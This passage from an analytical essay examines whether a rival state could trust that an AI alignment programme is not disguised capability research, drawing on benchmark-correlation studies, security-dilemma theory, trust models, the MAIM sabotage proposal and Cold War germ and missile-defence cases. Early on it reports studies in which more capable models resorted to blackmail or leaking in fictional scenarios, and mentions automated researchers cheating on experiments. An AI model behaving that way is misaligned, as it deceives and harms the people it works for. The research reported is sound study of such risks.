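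Some of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so the result is not fully independent. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for use by the Dutch government, found a similar gap in GPT-5, which came first for factual accuracy and last for honesty. Across all the models in that study, though, the more accurate ones were slightly more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

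In the widest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept 48 for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same property, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were clearly distinct from tests of whether it refuses harmless ones. The overall pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

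*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to distrust any single figure. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers widened the group to 40 models, and they could not tell from the data whether the relationship had really changed. Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on who had developed them, which is hard to explain if safety scores merely follow capability.

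### Are alignment and capability inseparable?

In a 2023 essay against pausing AI research, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment and capability are "almost inseparable". Belrose's examples of progress in alignment included preference training and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Belrose added that objecting that these methods also improved capability would only prove the point. Alignment researchers also need strong models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thought that their theories from before then had achieved little.

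According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), alignment problems may also hold back automated capability research, because a laboratory can't make full use of an AI system that it can't control. A method that stops automated researchers from cheating on their experiments might leave their test scores unchanged but still let the laboratory trust them with much more work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that safety and capability are connected, but conclude that researchers should choose their projects more carefully. Training on general preferences will tend to reward intelligence, because people prefer smarter assistants, but training on honesty or on detecting unusual inputs need not. Many other people already work on capability, and safety researchers can study the models they build without making better ones themselves. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that a laboratory may have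 little compute for safety once AI research speeds up sharply, and should not spend it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

The evidence favours Hendrycks and Mazeika on the narrower question of whether some safety projects are separate from capability research. Honesty, resistance to jailbreaks and calibration do not reliably improve as models become more capable. Specific safety fixes can also leave capability unchanged or lower it, as Chen and colleagues found with their automated alignment researchers. But no study has measured how much more work a laboratory can give an AI system when it trusts the system more.

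Belrose's argument is stronger on what safety research needs. A team may have to use a frontier model even if its results do nothing to improve one, and it would have no new models to study if everyone stopped building them. Belrose's examples also come from human preferences and scalable oversight, the areas where the 2024 study found the closest link with capability. It is fair to call much of the work in those areas inseparable from capability research, but not safety research in general.

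The disagreement is partly about which problems matter most. If the hardest part of alignment is supervising systems smarter than people, the most valuable safety research may also advance capability the most, and researchers who chose only projects with little capability gain would neglect it.

### What a laboratory could show a rival

Suppose a government gives its rival copies of a model from before and after a safety project. The rival could run its own capability tests on both. If the scores barely differed, it would have fair evidence that the project had done little to improve that model's performance on those tests. This comparison would be much more informative than a correlation across dozens of unrelated models.

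It would still leave out most of what the rival fears. The same method might add much more capability if it were applied to a larger model, or if it rewarded correct maths instead of honesty. Small gains could also go undetected. If 20 projects each raised a score by one point, a test that could only detect changes of at least five points would miss every one, although together they might add 20 points. This is one reason nobody can yet give a reliable figure for the spillover fraction in models such as Gan's.

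The laboratory could also choose whichever benchmark supports its claim. It could report the Brier score, which improves as models become more accurate, to advertise safety progress, then switch to a measure of calibration alone to argue that its safety work is separate from capability. It could make a similar choice with a bias test called BBQ. In the 2024 study, scores on BBQ's questions with a clear answer had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for its ambiguous questions. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning ability than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

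The choice of models also affects the result. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and say which ones are unsafe. Across their first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. If they had stopped at nine, they could have reported that the test mostly measured capability. R-Judge's headline score is also easy to inflate, because a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

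A rival would therefore want to choose the tests itself, but only after the laboratory had committed to a particular pair of models. The rival would also need a say in which safety projects to examine, because the laboratory could otherwise choose one with unusually little spillover into capability.

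## Why does a claim of safety research fail to reassure a rival state?

A government can easily call a programme safety research, and would do so even if the programme were a cover, so a rival learns little from the announcement alone. The remaining doubt can do harm even if both governments only want to be safe, because each may protect itself in ways that threaten the other. Political scientists worked out most of the reasons for this while studying ships, tanks and missiles.

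### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the best-known account. A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A family can put bars on its windows without threatening anyone else, but the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. No world government enforces promises between states, so Britain's neighbours had to plan for what the navy could do, whatever Britain intended.

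The severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage if a state can destroy its opponent's army and take territory more easily than it can defend its own. Each state then has to react strongly whenever its opponent arms, and in a crisis it may do better to strike first than to wait. The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. A fortress cannot invade anyone, while a tank can either lead an invasion or help to stop one. Jervis combined the variables into four cases:

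| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states can react slowly and may all be fairly safe |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no need of offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by building them |

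Jervis thought most of history came closest to the top right case. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left one, partly because its leaders wrongly expected a short war that favoured the attacker. A false belief that offence has the advantage can be as dangerous as a real advantage.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, dispute part of this account. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a strong advantage, but as offence gains ground their welfare falls and then rises, so they are worst off at an intermediate balance rather than when offence is strongest.

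AI research is not a weapon, so it fits Jervis's table only by analogy. Safety and capability research look much alike from outside, which puts them in the top row. The column depends on how much a lead in AI is worth and how quickly a rival could catch up or defend itself. Governments may disagree about both. A government that expected a lead of a few months to be decisive would behave as though it were in the top left case, even if it was wrong.

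Jervis's closest parallel to safety research concerns submarines. Nuclear-armed submarines were hard to find during the Cold War, so each superpower could count on being able to retaliate after an attack. Research on detecting submarines threatened that assurance. A peaceful state could have reassured its rival by giving up the research, but it needed the research to learn whether its own submarines were safe. AI laboratories face a similar problem with dangerous-capability testing, because it requires a highly capable model.

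### Defensive, civilian and safe are different claims

Governments that want to sound harmless may describe a programme as defensive, civilian or safety research. Any of these claims can be true when the others are false.

Diplomats between the world wars spent much of their time on the distinction Jervis draws between offence and defence. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the effort hopeless, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that people could still recognise the clear cases on either side of a blurred border.

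The question of whether a technology is military or civilian often comes before the question of whether it is offensive or defensive. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that it makes little sense to ask whether a stock of AI chips is offensive or defensive before anyone knows whether the armed forces will use it, since the same chips could model the climate or simulate a war. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, adds that the military–civilian question, unlike the offence–defence one, applies at every stage from early research to final use.

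The distinction between safety and capability research is separate from the distinctions between civilian and military work and between defensive and offensive work. A company that trains a better model for diagnosing disease is doing civilian capability research. An army that stops its drone-control model from misreading orders is doing military safety research, which may make its attacks more reliable. A search for flaws in power-grid software can be civilian, defensive and meant for safety, but produce a list of flaws that an attacker would want.

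A truthful answer to one of these questions can therefore leave a rival worried about the others. If inspectors confirmed that no soldier had ever worked on the alignment programme in the earlier example, the rival would still not know whether the programme was producing stronger models that the government's armed forces could adopt later.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Hickey builds on a theory, published in 2023 by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, of why states manage to limit some technologies with both military and civilian uses but not others. Part of their answer is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. When the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more before they can rule out cheating.

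Reassurance also depends on integration, meaning how widely a state uses the technology across its armed forces and economy. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn things unrelated to the agreement. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is not very integrated. A civilian enrichment plant can make fuel for a bomb, but inspectors there learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can let them in with little risk. Drones and cyber weapons have the same problem of distinguishing uses and are also highly integrated, which is the worst combination for an agreement.

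Hickey places general-purpose AI models near this worst case. The paper rates the distinguishability of data as low, of algorithms as very low, and of compute as low to medium. Only specialised military hardware rates high. One reason is that a developer can adapt a general civilian model to a military task with far less data than its original training needed. Another is that a finished model fits in a relatively small file, which its owner can move without much risk of detection.

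The theory applies to safety and capability research with little change. A laboratory can switch from one to the other within days by reassigning its chips. Integration is also high. In the earlier example, the same cluster runs alignment and capability research, serves users, and might also run work for the intelligence services. An inspector checking 30 percent of the chips could learn a great deal about the other 70 percent.

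Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about one kind of project, an attempt to build superintelligence, which is an AI system far better than people at almost every mental task. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI, and the economy would not yet depend on its product. They suggest keeping its chips separate from military ones so that inspectors see fewer secrets. They concede that cheaper training methods, or training spread over many sites, would make the project harder to recognise.

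This argument is convincing about whether a rival could notice a huge AI project, but less so about whether the rival could learn its purpose. From the outside, an alignment programme with thousands of automated researchers and 30 percent of a country's largest cluster would look much like an attempt to build superintelligence. Some of its staff might even describe it as preparation for such an attempt.

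### Why a sincere government may refuse inspection

States seldom let inspectors see everything, though an honest government could in principle do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An agreement to limit arms must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage.

Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that might monitor it. The first state keeps its promise not to arm only if

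$$\delta\left[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\right]S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt. $S$ is the value the agreement saves by avoiding arms and conflict, which the rival can use to reward compliance. $G$ is what a cheating state gains by succeeding, compared with what it would have after being caught and punished, and $k$ is the cost of trying. $\delta$ discounts anything that happens in the next period. The left side is the reward that a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

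A faster secret capability programme is harder to deter. To illustrate with invented numbers, let $S$ be 10, $G$ be 50 and $k$ be 1, and ignore $\delta$. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the rival must detect at least a third of failed attempts to make cheating unattractive. If the chance is 20 percent, the rival must detect at least seven-eighths of them. Automated research could raise the chance of success in each period by shortening the time that such a programme needs.

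The agreement also has an upper limit on openness. If inspectors learned too much, the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep its side of the bargain. With $\underline{\tau}$ as the least monitoring that deters cheating and $\overline{\tau}$ as the most that the inspected state can safely allow, an agreement that relies on inspection is possible only if

$$\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}$$

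Without this trade-off, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more monitoring. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of the trade-off in three very different settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

Refusing inspection is weak evidence of guilt. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the years before 2003 even though it no longer had the weapons they were looking for. It feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government.

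The trade-off is especially direct in AI, because an expert who studies a laboratory's best training methods can go home and use them. Inspecting a missile base may reveal where it is vulnerable, but it doesn't give the inspectors a missile. A sincere government might refuse to show its alignment research because the methods also improve capability, which is the same reason its rival is worried.

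### How a suspicious rival decides

The rival has to act on what evidence it has. Let $q$ be the probability, in the rival's judgement, that the alignment programme is really capability research. If the rival acts against a sincere programme, it suffers a loss $a$, such as the cost of a needless race. If it ignores a false one, it suffers a loss $b$ by falling behind. Its expected loss is $(1-q)a$ if it acts and $qb$ if it does nothing, so it does better to act when

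$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

New evidence $E$ changes the odds that the programme is sincere by a rule from probability theory, known as Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{sincere}\mid E)}{P(\text{cover}\mid E)} = \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{sincere})}{P(E\mid \text{cover})}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the evidence is if the programme is sincere with how likely it is if the programme is a cover. If the two are equally likely to produce the evidence, the fraction is 1 and $q$ doesn't change. A government could therefore publish hundreds of good alignment papers without reassuring anyone, if a government with something to hide would have told its AI agents to write just as many.

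Suppose that $q$ is 0.3, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 9. The rival thinks the programme is probably sincere. But the threshold is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, so it acts anyway, because being deceived would cost nine times as much as a false alarm. To bring $q$ down to 0.1, the odds in favour of sincerity have to rise from 7 to 3 up to 9 to 1:

$$\frac{9/1}{7/3} \approx 3.9$$

The reassuring evidence must therefore be about 3.9 times likelier to come from a sincere programme than from a cover. Much of what a government could easily offer would be far weaker. If a sincere government would certainly release its research code and a deceptive one would do so 90 percent of the time, the release lowers $q$ only from 0.30 to about 0.28. The rival would need 13 pieces of evidence this strong to reach the threshold, even if they were all independent. They rarely would be, since a government that had faked one would probably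 have faked the others.

The rival also needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. If it believed that falling behind would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold would be 0.01, and a sincere programme would have to be about 42 times as likely as a cover programme to produce the evidence.

Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They treat restraint on superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. The paper's table reverses these last two scores, but the argument only makes sense this way. A state should then hold back whenever it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will do the same. Imperfect verification could easily provide that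 much confidence.

The rival in the alignment example needed to be 90 percent sure that the programme was sincere entirely because of the losses assumed. Katzke and Futerman believe that a race could start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or destroy democracy in the country that wins. If the rival agreed, it would count racing by mistake as a much larger loss. With both $a$ and $b$ at 9, the threshold would be 0.5, and a rival with $q$ at 0.3 would no longer act. Persuading a rival that racing is dangerous can therefore work as well as persuading it that the programme is sincere.

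### What would make a signal convincing

A government could try to supply stronger evidence with a costly signal, an action that persuades because a deceiver would find it too expensive to copy. Let $C$ be the cost of the signal and $V$ the value of being believed. The signal separates sincere programmes from false ones if

$$C_{\text{sincere}} < V_{\text{sincere}} \quad \text{and} \quad C_{\text{cover}} > V_{\text{cover}}$$

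A sincere government then finds the signal worth sending and a deceiver does not, so the rival can trust any government that sends it.

An action that burdens every government equally may fail this test. A deceiver may value being believed more than an honest government does, because being believed lets it avoid a hostile response and also gain a secret lead. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to the honest government and 15 to the deceiver. If sending a signal meant a loss of 8 for either government, both would send it. If the loss were 12, only the deceiver would. A signal that meant a loss of 5 for the honest government and 20 for the deceiver would work, but it would have to remove something that capability research needs and safety research can do without.

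Safety and capability research share methods, so a state can give up few things that would hinder a deceptive programme much more than a sincere one. Giving up chips would slow both kinds of research. A promise to work only on old models would badly hinder a deceptive programme, but it would hinder a sincere one nearly as much if it studied how to supervise the newest models. A pause in capability training might hinder a deceptive programme more, provided that the rival could check it.

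Automation makes a false claim even easier to support because it reduces the resources that real safety research requires. A deceptive state could run a small, genuine alignment programme, publish its results and use most of the declared chips for something else. The results would be true, and other laboratories might find them useful.

Promises offer even less reassurance. A leader who breaks a public commitment loses some credibility, which may be enough to deter cheating on a minor agreement. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh the temptation to cheat when a state believes its survival is at risk.

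### Why proof of good intentions is not enough

Even a perfect signal would show only what the government intends now. Suppose that the rival, with $a$ still at 1, has become certain that the alignment programme is sincere, so that $q$ is zero. It still expects spillover to cost it 0.2. It also sees a 15 percent chance that a later government will divert the programme to capability research, which would cost it 9. Its expected loss from doing nothing is

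$$0.2 + 0.15 \times 9 = 1.55$$

This is more than the loss of 1 from acting, so if acting now would prevent both problems, the rival acts even against a programme it knows is honest. With these numbers, about a 9 percent chance of diversion would be enough to make the rival act.

Jervis considered uncertainty about future intentions a basic difficulty of international politics, because leaders cannot bind their successors or even be sure of their own future aims. But a rival can safely wait if it would notice a change of aims in time to respond. States that build only defensive weapons give others this kind of warning, since they would need time to build offensive ones. A laboratory that can give its AI agents new instructions overnight offers much less warning, and a large alignment programme would already have the chips and models it needed for capability research.

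Doubts about future governments do not always prevent agreement. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that changes of leadership and social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of the book.

### From racing to sabotage

Coe and Vaynman mention that a rival that decides to act could build more arms, impose sanctions, try to overthrow the other government, launch limited strikes or invade. They model all of these alike, as costly ways for a state to preserve its relative power.

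In practice, the harm from a mistaken response varies enormously, and so should the threshold. In these examples, $b$ is still 9 and each response would fully prevent the loss. If needlessly speeding up its own research would do the rival 1 unit of harm, it should speed up once $q$ exceeds 10 percent. If sabotaging a sincere programme would do it 9 units of harm, it should wait until $q$ exceeds 50 percent. If a mistaken airstrike could start a war and would do it 81 units of harm, it should wait until $q$ exceeds 90 percent. A doubtful rival would therefore usually start racing long before it considered an attack.

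Racing is also the most likely way for an unproved claim to feed rivalry. The rival might expand its own AI programme and call it alignment or defence. Because the first government knows its own programme is sincere, it may see no innocent reason for the response. Jervis notes that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others, so they easily mistake a frightened reaction for an aggressive one. The first government would then have to estimate its own $q$ for the rival's programme, with no better evidence than the rival had.

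Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to try to steal the research and the trained models, which would let them keep pace cheaply. Strict security might stop the theft, but a rival that could neither copy the project nor keep up with it would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think it might use a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to avoid a wider war.

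In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed making the threat of sabotage official policy, in a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would watch one another's AI projects and threaten to disable any that seemed likely to give one country sole control of superintelligence. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack, the sabotage would come before a project succeeded.

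A policy of deterrence depends on states being able to see which projects are dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they cannot see enough. Chips and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, yet an algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories and sites, which would leave spies too little time to understand it. Spying can also provoke a crisis, because an agent who monitors a project can steal from it.

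A state that can't observe its rival well can see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. In one of the article's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a superintelligence project, but China is only planning a national cloud service. In another, US spies miss an important new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Each side may also fear that the other is about to strike because of such an error, and so strike first.

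Under the MAIM proposal, states need to tell destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, so that they don't attack data centres that merely run consumer services. A large automated alignment programme is harder to classify than a data centre like that, because it studies frontier models and might help to build better ones. If states agreed never to sabotage safety research, every government would have a reason to call its most ambitious project safety research. But without that agreement, an honest alignment programme could become a target.

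### Can states live with the doubt?

This reasoning may overstate the likelihood of an attack. States have rarely been sure of one another's plans, and they usually accept the uncertainty. Coe and Vaynman observe that arming is common throughout history while war is rare. In their model, a state tolerates its rival's arming if the expected shift in power and the cost of the arms race are small enough.

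Jervis's explanation is that states are hard to destroy. A state that could survive being cheated has time to wait for better evidence, and its patience makes it less threatening to others. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, which could ignore most troubles in Europe until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and felt it had to react much earlier. Nuclear weapons can have a similar effect to Britain's geography, because a country that is sure it could retaliate after any attack can ignore all but the largest increases in its rival's arsenal.

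This reply is strong as long as those protections keep working. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if capability rose extremely fast and the result undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were slower, rivals could see it coming and build comparable systems. The main concern in the AI Frontiers article is the fast case, in which waiting for clearer evidence could mean losing the chance to respond.

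The disagreement therefore depends largely on $b$, the loss from trusting a false programme. A rival with secure nuclear forces, good cyber defences and capable AI of its own might put $b$ at 2 instead of 9, which would raise its threshold for acting to one in three. If it believed there was a 30 percent chance of deceit, it would then have no reason to act, even without new evidence.

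## What happened when earlier weapons programmes claimed to be defensive or absent?

Rival governments have doubted each other's claims about germ weapons, missile defences and nuclear bombs before. The Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme behind civilian institutes for almost two decades. The United States ran secret germ projects that were probably defensive but looked a lot like weapons work. Iraq lied about its weapons for years, and few governments fully believed it when it later said they were gone. South Africa, however, persuaded inspectors that it had given up its bombs. Site visits rarely settled these disputes without evidence from insiders, records or countable materials.

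### The Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans germ weapons but allows work on germs for protective or other peaceful purposes. It does not define defensive research and has no inspectors. In 1973 the Soviet Union, one of three governments with formal responsibility for the treaty, set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons.

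American analysts saw signs of the Soviet programme in the mid-1970s, when they noticed tall incinerator chimneys, animal pens, cold stores and double barbed-wire fences in satellite photographs of a military compound in Sverdlovsk. They correctly suspected that it was a germ weapons laboratory, as Leitenberg (2004) recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from the compound and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

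Western leaders did little until late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that only this defection made the intelligence credible enough to get the leaders' attention. George Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited British and American experts to see for themselves. Kelly took part in all the visits that followed.

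British and American inspectors visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent so long negotiating the rules that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, claiming that quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At the Leningrad institute once run by the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, the hosts said some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

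In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia then agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site. According to the text of the agreement published by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia, Britain and the United States would also look for equipment or excess capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose. This was more practical than asking what the scientists intended. At three of the four sites visited in 1993 and 1994, experts found evidence of past weapons work, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons.

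But Russia never let the visitors into its military laboratories. It also defined each site by legal ownership, which kept them out of suspicious buildings next door. The visits confirmed what the intelligence services already believed but did not produce what Kelly calls the "smoking gun". The most useful evidence about the visits came from another defector, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. He had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits and confirmed that his side had deceived the visitors.

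The Soviet Union, and later Russia, also insisted on return visits. A Soviet team toured American sites in December 1991, saw derelict equipment from a weapons programme that had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve. In 1994 Russian experts visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which was worried about its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The industry's anger was one reason the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the treaty in 2001.

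The process collapsed in 1996. By then nobody seriously disputed that the Soviet programme had existed, but Russia had not shown that it was over. Many of the people who had directed the secret work still ran the institutes, and Russia had never given a full account of what they had done.

### One experiment, two explanations

Even a well-informed defector could not always prove what an experiment was for. Alibek said that scientists at Koltsovo had put genes from a virus that causes brain inflammation into vaccinia, the harmless relative of smallpox used in vaccines. He called this a rehearsal for doing the same with smallpox. The institute acknowledged making the hybrid but said it wanted a better vaccine against the brain infection.

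Both explanations fitted the experiment. US Army scientists were using vaccinia in a similar way to develop vaccines, and one of them had lectured on the subject near Koltsovo. Leitenberg concludes that no one could settle the matter from the two claims alone. Alibek based his accusation on what he had learned while helping to run the programme. An outsider with only the laboratory notes could not have checked it.

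Suspicion could also fall on innocent work. In 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project accused German military scientists of crossing into offensive research, partly because their tularaemia bacteria carried genes for resistance to antibiotics. The bacteria already carried these genes when they arrived from a Swedish laboratory, where researchers had used the genes as markers to pick out modified cells, a routine technique. The genes were also unstable, and the antibiotics they resisted were not the preferred treatments for tularaemia. The group later accepted that the German army had no aggressive purpose. The accusation could be answered by tracing the history of the bacteria because it was specific enough to check.

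In 1993 a US military intelligence centre listed about 40 differences between biological weapons work and ordinary biology. For example, a weapons plant keeps its air pressure low so that germs cannot escape, while a drug factory keeps it high so that dirt cannot get in. A weapons plant may also use far more raw material than its declared products need. Leitenberg finds the list reasonably good at separating a weapons plant from a commercial one, but warns against relying on any single item. A public health laboratory that studies Ebola also has tight security and foreign germs, and Iraq's weapons programme never had a laboratory with the highest level of safety protection.

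The lists are much less useful for research. Leitenberg compared Soviet weapons research with vaccine and medical research elsewhere and found the same techniques, often applied to the same germs, so he could not tell the two kinds of research apart by looking at one project at a time.

### The American projects disclosed in 2001

President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, but his order allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. In September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) reported in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* how far the government had taken this exception. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse. A Pentagon team had assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. Both projects used harmless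 substitutes for the germs. The Pentagon was also planning to recreate a strain of anthrax, first made by Russian scientists, that might defeat the American vaccine.

Each project had a plausible defensive reason. The CIA had tried and failed to obtain a real Soviet bomb, and had reports that at least one country wanted to buy such bombs. Russia had repeatedly promised a sample of the new anthrax and never sent it. The factory was built partly to test whether anyone would notice a secret germ plant. But a suspicious rival would have seen a bomb, a factory and a more dangerous germ. Some American officials admitted they would have protested loudly if an unfriendly country had done the same.

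The government's experts disagreed about whether the bomb was legal. CIA lawyers said it was, because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official replied that the treaty bans even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Any government that wanted to cheat could also make the CIA's argument, and both Iraq and the Soviet Union had called their weapons programmes defensive.

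American leaders could not have vouched for all this work. The Pentagon never told the White House about the factory, and nobody briefed President Bill Clinton on the projects. Clinton could have sincerely but wrongly denied that the factory existed.

The United States also did not include the projects in the declarations it made each year to build confidence in the treaty. Those declarations also left out two chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, with volumes of 70 and 155 cubic metres. The draft inspection agreement would have required governments to declare any such chamber of 5 cubic metres or more.

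In 1989 David Huxsoll, a former director of the US Army's main biodefence institute, told Congress that basic research looks much the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon, but that the later stages differ. He said vaccine developers weaken or kill the germ, while weapons developers make it more harmful and more stable, produce large quantities and work out how to spread it. Leitenberg argues that some of the American work of the following years counted as weapons development by this standard. The institute had earlier declined to recreate the Russian anthrax because doing so might break the treaty.

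Foreign governments said little about the disclosures, as Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. The attacks of 11 September came a week later and took most of their attention. No evidence has since emerged that the United States was building a germ arsenal, though experts still disagree about whether the projects were legal. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". He would have done such work openly, because other countries tend to assume the worst about a secret programme once they discover it.

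Besides raising suspicion, the secrecy helped to block inspections that might have exposed other countries' weapons, even though the programme was probably defensive in intent. Officials told Miller and colleagues that wanting to keep such projects hidden was a significant reason for rejecting the draft inspection agreement.

### Missile defence and the offer to share it

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, was never secret. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes an official description of it as a research programme to show, by the early 1990s, whether the United States could defend itself and its allies against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders knew what the Americans were trying to build, but they worried about how a future president might use it.

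Soviet leaders mainly feared that a missile shield would make it safer for the United States to attack first. A shield that could stop 500 nuclear warheads would be almost useless against a surprise Soviet attack with 5,000. But if the United States attacked first and left the Soviet Union with only 400 usable warheads, the same shield could stop all of them when the Soviet Union retaliated.

Reagan tried to answer this fear when he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said that the United States could not launch such an attack and did not want to. He also proposed a treaty to abolish all offensive ballistic missiles and share the benefits of missile defence. He argued that if neither side had ballistic missiles, neither could gain an advantage by combining them with a shield. The next morning, according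 to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he added that sharing would be in America's interest because the technology would not be a threat if everyone had it.

Gorbachev did not take Reagan's offer to share the missile shield seriously. He pointed out that the United States would not even share equipment for oil wells or dairies with the Soviet Union. Reagan would also have left office before there was a working shield to share, and a later president could have refused to share it.

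Gorbachev asked instead for limits on the work. A 1972 treaty restricted missile defences, and he wanted both countries to promise not to leave it for ten years and to keep SDI research inside laboratories. The final American offer, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), included the ten-year promise but allowed any research, development and testing that the treaty permitted. Gorbachev insisted on the laboratory limit, Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

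The Soviet Union was not a neutral judge of missile defence. In 1987 Reagan said that more than 10,000 Soviet scientists were working on military lasers and that a huge radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Stop Charade’ About Missile Shield, Reagan Tells Kremlin*. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

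The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, so nobody found out whether it would have shared one. The physicist Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet scientists argued that their country could defeat a shield with cheap countermeasures. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed that December. He still did not trust Reagan's promise to share, but he seems to have decided that being wrong about SDI would be less dangerous than he had feared. When being wrong is less dangerous, a country needs less proof, and the same is true of a rival suspicious of an alignment programme.

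### Iraq's false denials and its true one

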